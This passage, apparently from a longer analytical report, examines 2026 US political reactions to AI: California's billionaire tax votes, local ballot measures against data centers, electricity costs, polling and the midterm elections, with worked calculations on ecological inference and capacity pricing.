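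The campaign gave ordinary people reasons to identify with opponents of the tax. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, describe how police and firefighters' unions promoted Proposition 42 as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, while billionaires contributed $159 million to support it. Opponents of Proposition 40 also warned that a tax on billionaires could later spread to everyone's savings. A retired firefighter who hears this may start to see himself as a potential taxpayer, as Sands thought the Bostonians she studied did.

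Walters (2026) recalls in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that the tax was popular earlier in the year and then fell behind in the polls, as one would expect if the spending worked. A University of California, Berkeley, poll of registered voters in October found 45% in favor, 43% opposed and 12% undecided. If that poll was right and all of these people voted, about three-quarters of the undecided must have voted no to produce a 52–48 defeat.

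Money may not be the whole reason, because people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no. By Walters's count, 141 of the 410 citizens' initiatives that have qualified for the California ballot since 1911 have become law, about a third. In 2020, Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have raised property taxes on large businesses to fund schools and local services, by 52% to 48%. That measure had nothing to do with AI wealth, and the vote took place two years before ChatGPT came out. The AI boom may have increased support for taxing the rich, with the campaign canceling out the gain, or it may have changed very little.

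The spending also matters for public legitimacy. A few billionaires paid for the campaign and secured a constitutional ban that protects their own assets, which fits Mowshowitz's worry that wealth becomes power. Proposition 42 won't be easy to repeal, but many voters may not accept it, since 48% wanted the tax it was meant to block. Khanna and the union both told supporters that the fight would continue.

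### Why precinct totals can't reveal motives

A precinct map shows how areas voted, not how individuals did. Suppose 60% of a precinct's voters rent and 60% of its voters voted for the tax. Every renter may have voted yes and every owner no. The result would be the same if every owner and only a third of the renters voted yes, because 40 owners and 20 renters out of every 100 voters also make 60 yes votes. Based on the precinct total alone, support among renters could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

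Researchers can narrow this range by comparing precincts. The yes share in a precinct is

T = x · R + (1 − x) · W,

where x is the share of voters who rent, R is the yes share among renters and W is the yes share among owners. Suppose that one precinct has 80% renters and votes 62% yes, while another has 20% renters and votes 38% yes. If R and W are the same in both precincts, the only solution is R = 70% and W = 30%. Renters would then be more than twice as likely as owners to support the tax.

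The weak point is the assumption that R and W are the same everywhere. The same totals would appear if renting made no difference and everyone in the first precinct, owner or renter, was 62% likely to vote yes because of something about the neighborhood. That could be the sight of AI wealth nearby, which is what a test of local comparison needs to detect, but this method would count its effect as an effect of renting. Social scientists call the mistake of inferring individual behavior from group totals the ecological fallacy.

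People also move between precincts for reasons related to how they vote. Woodbury moved to Carnelian Bay, in Placer County. If he registered there and voted for the tax out of resentment of San Francisco's AI employees, his vote was counted in one of the counties most opposed to it. The people whom rents have hurt most may no longer appear in San Francisco's results.

Statewide totals have the same limitation. On November 9, no had 52.9% of the vote on Proposition 40 and yes had 51.7% on Proposition 42, and both positions protected billionaires' wealth. If the same people voted on both measures, the share who took both positions could be anywhere from about 5% to 52%, so the totals don't show whether a single bloc of voters was behind both results.

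### What could show them

More detailed analysis is possible in San Francisco because its elections department publishes an anonymous record of each ballot. Researchers could count how many people in each neighborhood voted to keep the tax on high incomes but against the tax on billionaires. Those voters would be the most interesting for Cowen's theory, though the records wouldn't show their incomes or their reasons.

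A precinct study could also use the income tax as a control, as Sands used plastic bags. For each precinct, researchers would calculate

Gap = (yes share on the billionaire tax) − (yes share on the high-income tax).

Subtracting removes much of an area's general willingness to tax the rich. Researchers could then check whether the gap was larger near recent concentrations of AI wealth, among precincts with similar incomes, party registration, shares of renters and use of public health insurance. They would have to exclude precincts where AI employees live, since those employees vote too, and study neighboring precincts instead. A positive result would show that something about proximity matters, but the cause could still be rent rather than social comparison.

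Only a survey could separate the effect of rent on people's votes from the effect of comparing themselves with others. It would ask people how much of their income goes on housing, whether they know anyone who has grown rich from AI, whom they compare themselves with, and how they voted. Unhappy people might remember more rich acquaintances, so the researchers would also need an experiment. They could randomly assign respondents to be told what AI employees in their own line of work earn, what the founders are worth, how much rents have risen, or nothing, and then ask everyone about both taxes. Detecting a five-point difference between any two groups would take roughly 1,600 people in each.

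Researchers could also interview the same San Franciscans before and after the companies list and employees can sell their shares, to see whether attitudes change when the cash arrives. The respondents wouldn't have chosen the date. The union says it plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't fund health care, although it would now also have to ask voters to change the constitution. If the tax is on the ballot again, researchers could compare how much each precinct's vote has changed since 2026, when much of the new wealth was still on paper.

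## Local votes against data centers, 2025 to 2026

On the same day that Californians voted on the fortunes AI had created, voters in dozens of towns decided a more concrete question about data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings of computers on which companies train and run AI models. A data center may bring a town noise, new power lines and higher electricity bills, but it makes hardly any residents rich, so there are few neighbors to envy. If resentment came mainly from local comparison, these towns should have been fairly calm.

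### Forty of 41 measures

Voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures in 10 states (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio held 21 of the votes. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026) counts 42 questions in 39 places, and data centers lost every one. That count leaves out Harwood, probably because the measure there covered all large industrial projects.

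The measures varied widely in strength. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists five complete bans in California, Florida and Ohio, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine, and two measures in Illinois that only expressed opposition. Others changed zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size.

In Miklian's 42 contests, the side opposed to data centers won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%. By comparison, California's billionaire tax got about 48%. Of the 38 places whose 2024 presidential vote Miklian could match, 29 had voted Republican. In a July poll described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. The ballot results hardly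 show this party gap. Trenton, Ohio, gave Trump 77.0% of the two-party vote in 2024, and 79.7% of its voters backed restrictions in 2026. If the same people voted both times, at least 74% of Trenton's Trump voters must have backed the restrictions.

The towns that voted aren't a random sample. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so towns with little opposition were less likely to hold a vote. But in a national NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost exactly the median share who voted against data centers in the local measures.

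By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them that year. Many are weaker than they seem. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers for 180 days but let two projects already seeking permits go ahead. Miklian found that builders had started work on 16% of projects in counties that restricted data centers within six months of the announcement, compared with 47% elsewhere. But most of the restricted projects were new, and after he adjusted for the projects' date and size, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points and could be zero.

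### Harwood, Clarksville and DeForest

In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 residents 10 miles from Fargo, rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that the developer Applied Digital could build a 280-megawatt data center for Oracle. The developer promised jobs and economic benefits. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements that July, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Michael Swartz, a software developer in the town, worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. He and other residents formed Voices of Harwood and put an amendment to the town's charter on the ballot.

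The amendment would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the town approved any large industrial project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. The mayor argued that it would burden a town of Harwood's size and could affect other businesses. Swartz blamed the defeat on a rewritten ballot summary that made the proposal sound more onerous. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) describes mailers against the amendment that the regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for. The amendment wouldn't have affected the existing data center, so the result is weak evidence about whether residents would have chosen the data center if someone had asked them in 2025.

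The industry won again on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where the company Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center. Voters let the local government issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). In such deals, the town typically owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, which makes agreed payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. The town doesn't normally have to repay the bonds itself. Residents had forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of two council ordinances, but the vote did not directly decide whether Serverfarm could build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

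Construction was under way in both towns before anyone voted. People may come to accept a data center once it is there, or they may see little point in voting against one they can't stop. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opposition in Clarksville began late, only after developers had started clearing trees. Mandan, North Dakota, should provide a useful contrast on December 15, when it votes on banning large data centers before a planned one has broken ground.

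DeForest, Wisconsin, never held a vote, but its officials had negotiated the most generous offer of the three. QTS, a developer, wanted to build a $12 billion data center on 1,600 acres next to the village of 12,000 people. According to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026), QTS would have guaranteed about $12 million a year in property tax, or about $1,000 per resident, although schools and other local bodies would have shared it. The deal also included tens of millions of dollars for the local river, affordable housing and other needs, and protections for electricity customers. Officials had met the developer seven months before they told the public. They dropped the project in January 2026, the day after a news site reported on such secret talks.

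People in all three places complained about secrecy, and that complaint doesn't fit neatly under envy or material loss. People in Harwood said they deserved a say. A council that signs a confidentiality agreement may get better terms, but residents who would have accepted those terms may still object to how the council reached them.

### How a data center can raise a power bill

A data center's noise reaches only the people who live nearby, but its demand for electricity can raise bills across several states. Fortune (2026) reported in May that data centers use roughly 4.4% of America's electricity, up from 1.9%.

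Many grid operators hold auctions to make sure there will be enough power plants for the busiest hour of the year. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it took. Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts and the last accepted offer is $50 per megawatt per day. Customers pay $5 million a day. If data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, the operator may have to accept offers as high as $300. The total rises to $31.5 million a day, of which the data centers pay $1.5 million. Everyone else pays $30 million, six times as much as before, without using any more power.

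In PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and then to $329.17, the most the rules allowed. A household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the busiest hour accounts for $26 a year at the first price and $246 at the second. The auction that set the second price cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centers, which would be about $156 of the household's $246. Households pay less of this where their utility owns power plants or has long-term contracts.

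Data centers can raise or lower what other customers pay for the grid. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. Data centers then buy another 5 billion. If the new lines and substations cost $100 million a year, the charge falls to 4 cents for everyone. If they cost $400 million, it rises to 6 cents. Other customers pay less than before if the extra cost stays below $250 million a year, or if the data centers pay for the new equipment themselves.

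This is why estimates differ. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that growing demand tended to lower average electricity prices in American states between 2019 and 2024. The market monitor's figure covers a later period, when PJM was running short of spare power plants, so both can be right. The effect on a household's bill depends on where it lives and who pays for the wires.

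Voters mostly expect to pay more for energy. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents in a December 2025 poll were very concerned about the effect of data centers on energy prices. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, as saying that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. In Georgia, where bills had become a contentious issue, Democrats won two seats in 2025 on the commission that regulates utilities, after decades of Republican control, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

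### Water, land and quality of life

Power bills may not be the main reason for opposition. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), half of those who opposed a data center in their area mentioned its effect on local resources. Fewer mentioned quality of life (22%), their living costs (20%) or pollution (16%). "Local resources" could include electricity as well as water and land, so the survey doesn't show how much bills matter.

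Data centers use a modest amount of water nationally. They consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 and about as much as 580,000 people use at home at 80 gallons a day each. A single large site can still strain the supply of a small or dry town, and a Cornell study cited by Fortune projects that AI's water demand in 2030 could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans.

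People also object to losing open land. The DeForest site would have covered 2.5 square miles that the village would have had to annex from a neighboring town. In a summer 2026 survey reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), 49% said they would rather leave nearby land undeveloped than have a data center on it, even if the land had no other viable use.

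Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, tried to compare these motives in a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, which the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) summarizes. Two-thirds thought a local data center would raise electricity prices. Those who thought it would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it, but that difference shrank by about half once he accounted for people's other expectations. The effect people expected on their community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else he measured.

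That result is weaker than it looks. Asking whether a project would make a town a worse place to live is close to asking whether someone wants it there, so the answers are bound to agree. Someone worried about the power bill may also count a higher bill as a loss of quality of life. The survey suggests opposition has several causes, but it can't reliably rank them.

### Closed schools and tax breaks

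Opponents do compare themselves with others, though seldom in the way Cowen had in mind. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, Texas, who said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were also giving billions to data centers. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of close to $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First.

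Rodriguez compares how one government treats a town with how it treats a company. This is a claim about fairness, close to Runciman's group deprivation. Unlike envy, the complaint would not ease if the companies lost money, because the schools would still be closed.

The complaint holds up only if Texas could have kept the tax revenue. If the companies would have gone to another state had Texas not offered the exemption, Texas gave up little. Miklian cites research finding that governments have often paid companies for location decisions the companies had already made, which supports Rodriguez. Many voters elsewhere seem to agree with him. In a July 2026 Virginia poll, over 70% of registered voters opposed sales tax exemptions for data centers and nearly 80% wanted the facilities to pay extra for the power demand they create, according to Orlando (2026), in *VCU POLL*.

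A data center creates some local winners, chiefly the people who sell the land. Fracking, which extracts gas from shale, created many more, because energy companies paid landowners for leases. Miklian describes a 2016 study of New York which found that residents were more likely to win a local ban where they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners stood to earn money from leases. If envy of neighbors had driven the bans, residents might have been angrier in towns with more of these landowners. The finding fits self-interest better, since people who expect lease payments vote to protect them.

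Voters punished local officials when they had the chance. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. They could not remove anybody at Meta, so the recall doesn't show whom they blamed most. The farm laborers of 1830 also targeted the people they could reach.

### Is it a vote on AI?

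The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The institute concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but treated a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. If so, the votes reflect a good deal of aggregate comparison, or at least anger at a distant elite.

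Ansolabehere reached the opposite conclusion, that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other large projects. On his scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and warehouses 0.61. Both studies may have been right at the time. His survey dates from November 2025, and data centers had become a national issue by the summer of 2026, when the institute began its surveys.

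Other evidence suggests that opposition to data centers is not simply a verdict on AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, to 61% in the summer of 2026, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In April, Change Research told some respondents that data centers power AI and didn't mention AI to others. National opposition was 55% among those told about AI and 51% among the rest, and the two groups barely differed when asked about their own area. By then, though, many people would have thought of AI without prompting.

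People can also expect AI to be useful and still resent the companies that own it. A test of aggregate comparison would need to measure resentment of AI billionaires separately from opinions of the technology, and none of these polls did.

### Opposition by distance

The three explanations predict different patterns on a map. Noise and lost farmland should produce strong opposition near a site that fades within a few miles. Higher power bills should produce roughly equal opposition across the whole region served by the same grid. Anger at distant billionaires should appear everywhere. Change Research asked about construction at three distances:

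| Share opposed | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In their local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| On property near their home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

Opposition is strongest close to home, as material grievance predicts. But opposition rose everywhere, and the gap between the top and bottom rows narrowed from 26 points to about 20. Living close to a site can't account for the rise, because most people don't live near one. People's view of data centers in general changed in those 13 months, whether because of power bills, dislike of the companies, or news reports about other towns.

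Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans knew of a data center near their home, and another 15% thought there might be one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents knew of one nearby, and concludes that most opposition doesn't come from neighbors. That conclusion goes too far, because if 8% of all Americans live near a data center, most opponents will live far from one even if every neighbor is opposed. The useful comparison is between neighbors and other people, and if both figures are right, opponents are as likely as other Americans to know of a data center near them.

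Polls also differ on the level of opposition. In the June poll that Axios describes, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, although 49% favored a moratorium on new construction. In Change Research's April poll, only 17–18% supported a data center near their home. The difference probably comes from the wording and from how easily people could decline to take a side, so comparisons within a single poll are safer.

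Actual votes would be better evidence than answers about a hypothetical building. For wind farms, the political scientist Leah Stokes found in 2016 that Ontario's governing party lost 4% to 10% of the vote in areas close to turbines, with the effect reaching about 3 kilometers. Voters seem to have reacted to the turbines themselves, since people farther away paid for the same energy policy. Ohio's precinct results could support a similar study if it compared precincts in the same city with similar incomes and party loyalties.

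The county data are a rougher test. Miklian found that 27% of counties with a recorded project had adopted a restriction, against 10% of those without one. Having a project nearby matters, but 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no project on record, so their councils acted before residents had heard any noise or seen a neighbor sell a farm.

Restrictions may also spread through activists, as riots did in 1830. Counties adopted restrictions in about one in 900 county-months overall, but in 16 of 230 county-months when they shared an opposition group with a county that had just adopted one. This comparison exaggerates the activists' effect, because they organize where people are already worried. Once Miklian controlled for local conditions, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether activists had any effect.

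### What companies offered, and whether it worked

Developers have tried to win towns over with cash and with community benefit agreements, contracts that promise a town money or protections in return for accepting a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements. President Trump proposed in October that companies pay residents a "dividend."

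In a poll of 2,500 registered voters that month, a majority said no one-time payment would persuade them to accept a data center near their home, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000. A developer offered that amount to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, some of whom compared it to a bribe.

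Comparison with neighbors can't explain such refusals. Suppose every household on a street earns $60,000 and receives $10,000. With γ at 0.5, the payment feels like only about $4,800 because the neighbors got it too, but it is still a gain. The refusals look more like rejected offers in the ultimatum game, although players there usually accept a better offer and these voters said they would accept none. Some of them may only have been expressing disapproval, which they could do in a poll without giving up any money.

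Protection from higher bills is more popular than cash. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that 56% of voters supported Trump's pledge to have technology companies build their own power plants, with 14% opposed, and that 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. But people who like the pledge may still not want a data center. The DeForest project failed even though its package included protection for electricity customers, although residents there were arguing about the secret talks and paid little attention to the terms.

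The industry answers that towns are turning down investment they need. Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, said the company chose Harwood partly because it could bring jobs and other economic benefits there, and that it holds more public meetings than the law requires. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wrote that data centers are to AI what highways were to cars, and that blocking them would leave the country with less investment and fewer opportunities. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes developers putting closed paper mills and aluminum smelters back to use as data centers.

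The evidence on tax revenue is better than the evidence on jobs. An extra $1,000 a year per resident, as in DeForest, could pay for a lot of schooling, at least where a town doesn't give up the tax in negotiations. Miklian calls the gains from jobs and taxes typically slim, which seems to understate the tax gains in a case like DeForest. Castro's argument concerns the whole country, so it doesn't explain why a particular town should put up with the noise.

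Nearly two-thirds of respondents to Ansolabehere's survey expected a data center to bring long-term jobs and economic growth, but opposition still rose sharply over the following months. Virginia leads the country in planned data centers, so it is a good test of whether familiarity and tax revenue win people over. In 2023, 69% of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share has since fallen so far that data centers are almost as unwelcome there as nuclear power plants, and that support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% to 37%.

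## The 2026 US elections and national rules for AI

A town can keep out a data center, but only states and Congress can regulate the companies that build AI. On the day of the data center votes, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins after many of their candidates had campaigned against the AI industry. How much that campaigning helped them would help show whether discontent in towns carries over into national politics.

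### Who people think will gain

In June 2026, Ipsos asked 1,533 American workers who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% said only or mostly business owners and executives, 6% said workers would get most or all of the benefit, and one in seven said nobody would benefit. Groundwork is an advocacy group, and wording that sets workers against owners encourages people to take sides, but it is unlikely to account for a 45-point gap.

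Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to harm them personally. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported a similar pattern in an April Fox News poll. Voters who thought AI hurt job creation outnumbered those who thought it helped by 35 points. The gap was 15 points for the national economy and 5 for people's daily lives.

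Many people therefore expect the main losses to fall on others. That is closer to Runciman's group deprivation than to envy of a neighbor or worry about one's own power bill. But people also often rate their own finances better than the country's in ordinary economic surveys, so part of the difference may be unrelated to AI.

In the Ipsos survey, 46% of college graduates thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. In Hirschman's terms, many graduates still expect their lane to move. If AI takes over their work instead, they will be more disappointed than people who never expected to gain from it.

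Most Americans want rules for AI but doubt that anyone will make good ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about 60% were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. An October poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

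Confidence in government regulation of AI also follows the party in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked it. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The shift probably reflects the change of president more than new views about AI regulation itself. Supporters of whichever party had just lost the White House would probably distrust a federal AI agency from the start.

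Other democracies share some of this pessimism. Few of the Britons in Jacobs's survey expected ordinary citizens to benefit from AI. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of Britons said they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. Trust in government to regulate AI varies much more between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI. The share was 89% in India and 44% in the United States, which was lower than in most of the countries surveyed.

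### How candidates used AI

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the midterms. Democrats campaigned on these issues far more often. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran ads about AI or the technology industry, spending about $60 million. It found two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, but the increase is still informative because campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it.

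Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Others were about protecting children or insurers using AI to deny health care. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Some Republicans joined in. Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, and a Trump-backed super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers.

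The approach had worked in Virginia in 2025, when Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity, GZERO Media notes. In 2026, Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

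Some candidates turned a local complaint into one about a distant elite. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in South Carolina after calling her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline." In her victory speech, she said people should decide what happens in their own communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies in Washington, D.C." (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). None of these messages encourages resentment of a neighbor or colleague who has done well from AI, but this is weak evidence against local envy because no candidate would campaign against voters' own relatives.

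### Did AI decide votes?

Polls gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll rated AI and data centers as crucial to their vote or a major influence on it. But in an October New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers would matter most to their vote, while 22% said the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

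Both results can be true. Voters can consider several issues major, and some will agree that an issue matters because a pollster mentions it. Only people who rank an issue near the top are likely to switch parties over it. If 3% of voters put AI first and voted 80–20 for Democrats instead of splitting evenly, the Democratic margin would have grown by 1.8 percentage points. If 0.5% of voters did so, it would have grown by 0.3 points. Either shift could decide a close race, but not an election in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

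Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees. It cites the exit polls and argues that anger about data centers fed the wider anger about prices. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests an explanation, which is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the message most where they were already struggling.

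The clearest reason to side with Hashim is how Republicans voted. Most of them opposed a new data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Trenton, Ohio, where most Trump voters must have backed restrictions, may be typical. People can vote against a data center on a local ballot without abandoning their party, and many evidently did. The discontent spread from towns to the nation as an opinion but had less effect on votes.

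Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the day after the election, 13 were boosters, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). To tell whether boosters were more likely to lose, we would also need to know the share of boosters among Republicans who won equally tough races. If that share was 80%, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance alone.

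### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, fought over regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

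Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham's losing campaign and, by Gage's count, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's record suggests the money mattered little. It backed candidates in both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry network, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by the safety network. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, party should not have predicted the results so well.

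A Democratic primary in New York allows a comparison between candidates of the same party. The industry-backed group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Gage also describes a third group, AI populists, who object less to the technology than to who controls it. Their super PACs targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. She warns that the effect of the money is hard to isolate, because most of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for the party.

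The results are evidence against the strongest fears about the political power of the wealthy. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, expects AI to do more harm because a handful of billionaires already have so much political influence, unless AI itself provokes a reaction against them. Billionaires' spending achieved little in these races, but in California their spending on the tax measures won them nearly everything they wanted. Money may sway voters more on a complicated ballot measure than in a choice between a Democrat and a Republican.

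### Attacks on people linked to AI

A few people went beyond voting and turned to threats or violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI confirmed the attack, as well as threats at its headquarters, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about the danger AI posed to humanity, which suggests he was driven more by fear of the technology than by resentment of Altman's wealth.

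The same week, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that said "No data centers." Two crimes don't show how most people feel, but they do show that anger about AI can be directed at local officials as well as distant figures like the first target.

### Bills in Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the most sweeping proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, as well as any system with at least one trait on a list of "precursors". It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics at Reason argue that the list is broad enough to make some of today's AI illegal.

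The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Hashim estimated the day after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Democrats are also divided. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect them to fracture because they won with many kinds of candidates and little consensus. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress.

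Congress is more likely to regulate AI than to ban it or do nothing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, already has a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and a Democratic one, Lori Trahan. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger version in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks AI companies will resist less than before, and that Trump might sign the bill because he hates losing. The point about Trump is a guess about his motives, so the forecast is less certain than the election result it relies on.

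### A patchwork of local vetoes

National rules could be unstable in two ways. Towns and states could block or regulate AI separately until companies face different rules in each place. Or discontent could be so broad and shallow that national rules change with every election.

The first is already happening with data centers. After the ballot measures, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned new data center capacity in the United States. Developers choosing a site can't predict the vetoes, but each one may last because it has support from both parties. Some American counties have banned alcohol sales since the 1930s while their neighbors allow them, and this uneven arrangement has been stable.

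Laws about the AI itself are different, because a model trained in one state is available in all of them. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry wants federal preemption, a national law that would override such state laws. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* argued that the order defied voters in states as different as California and South Dakota.

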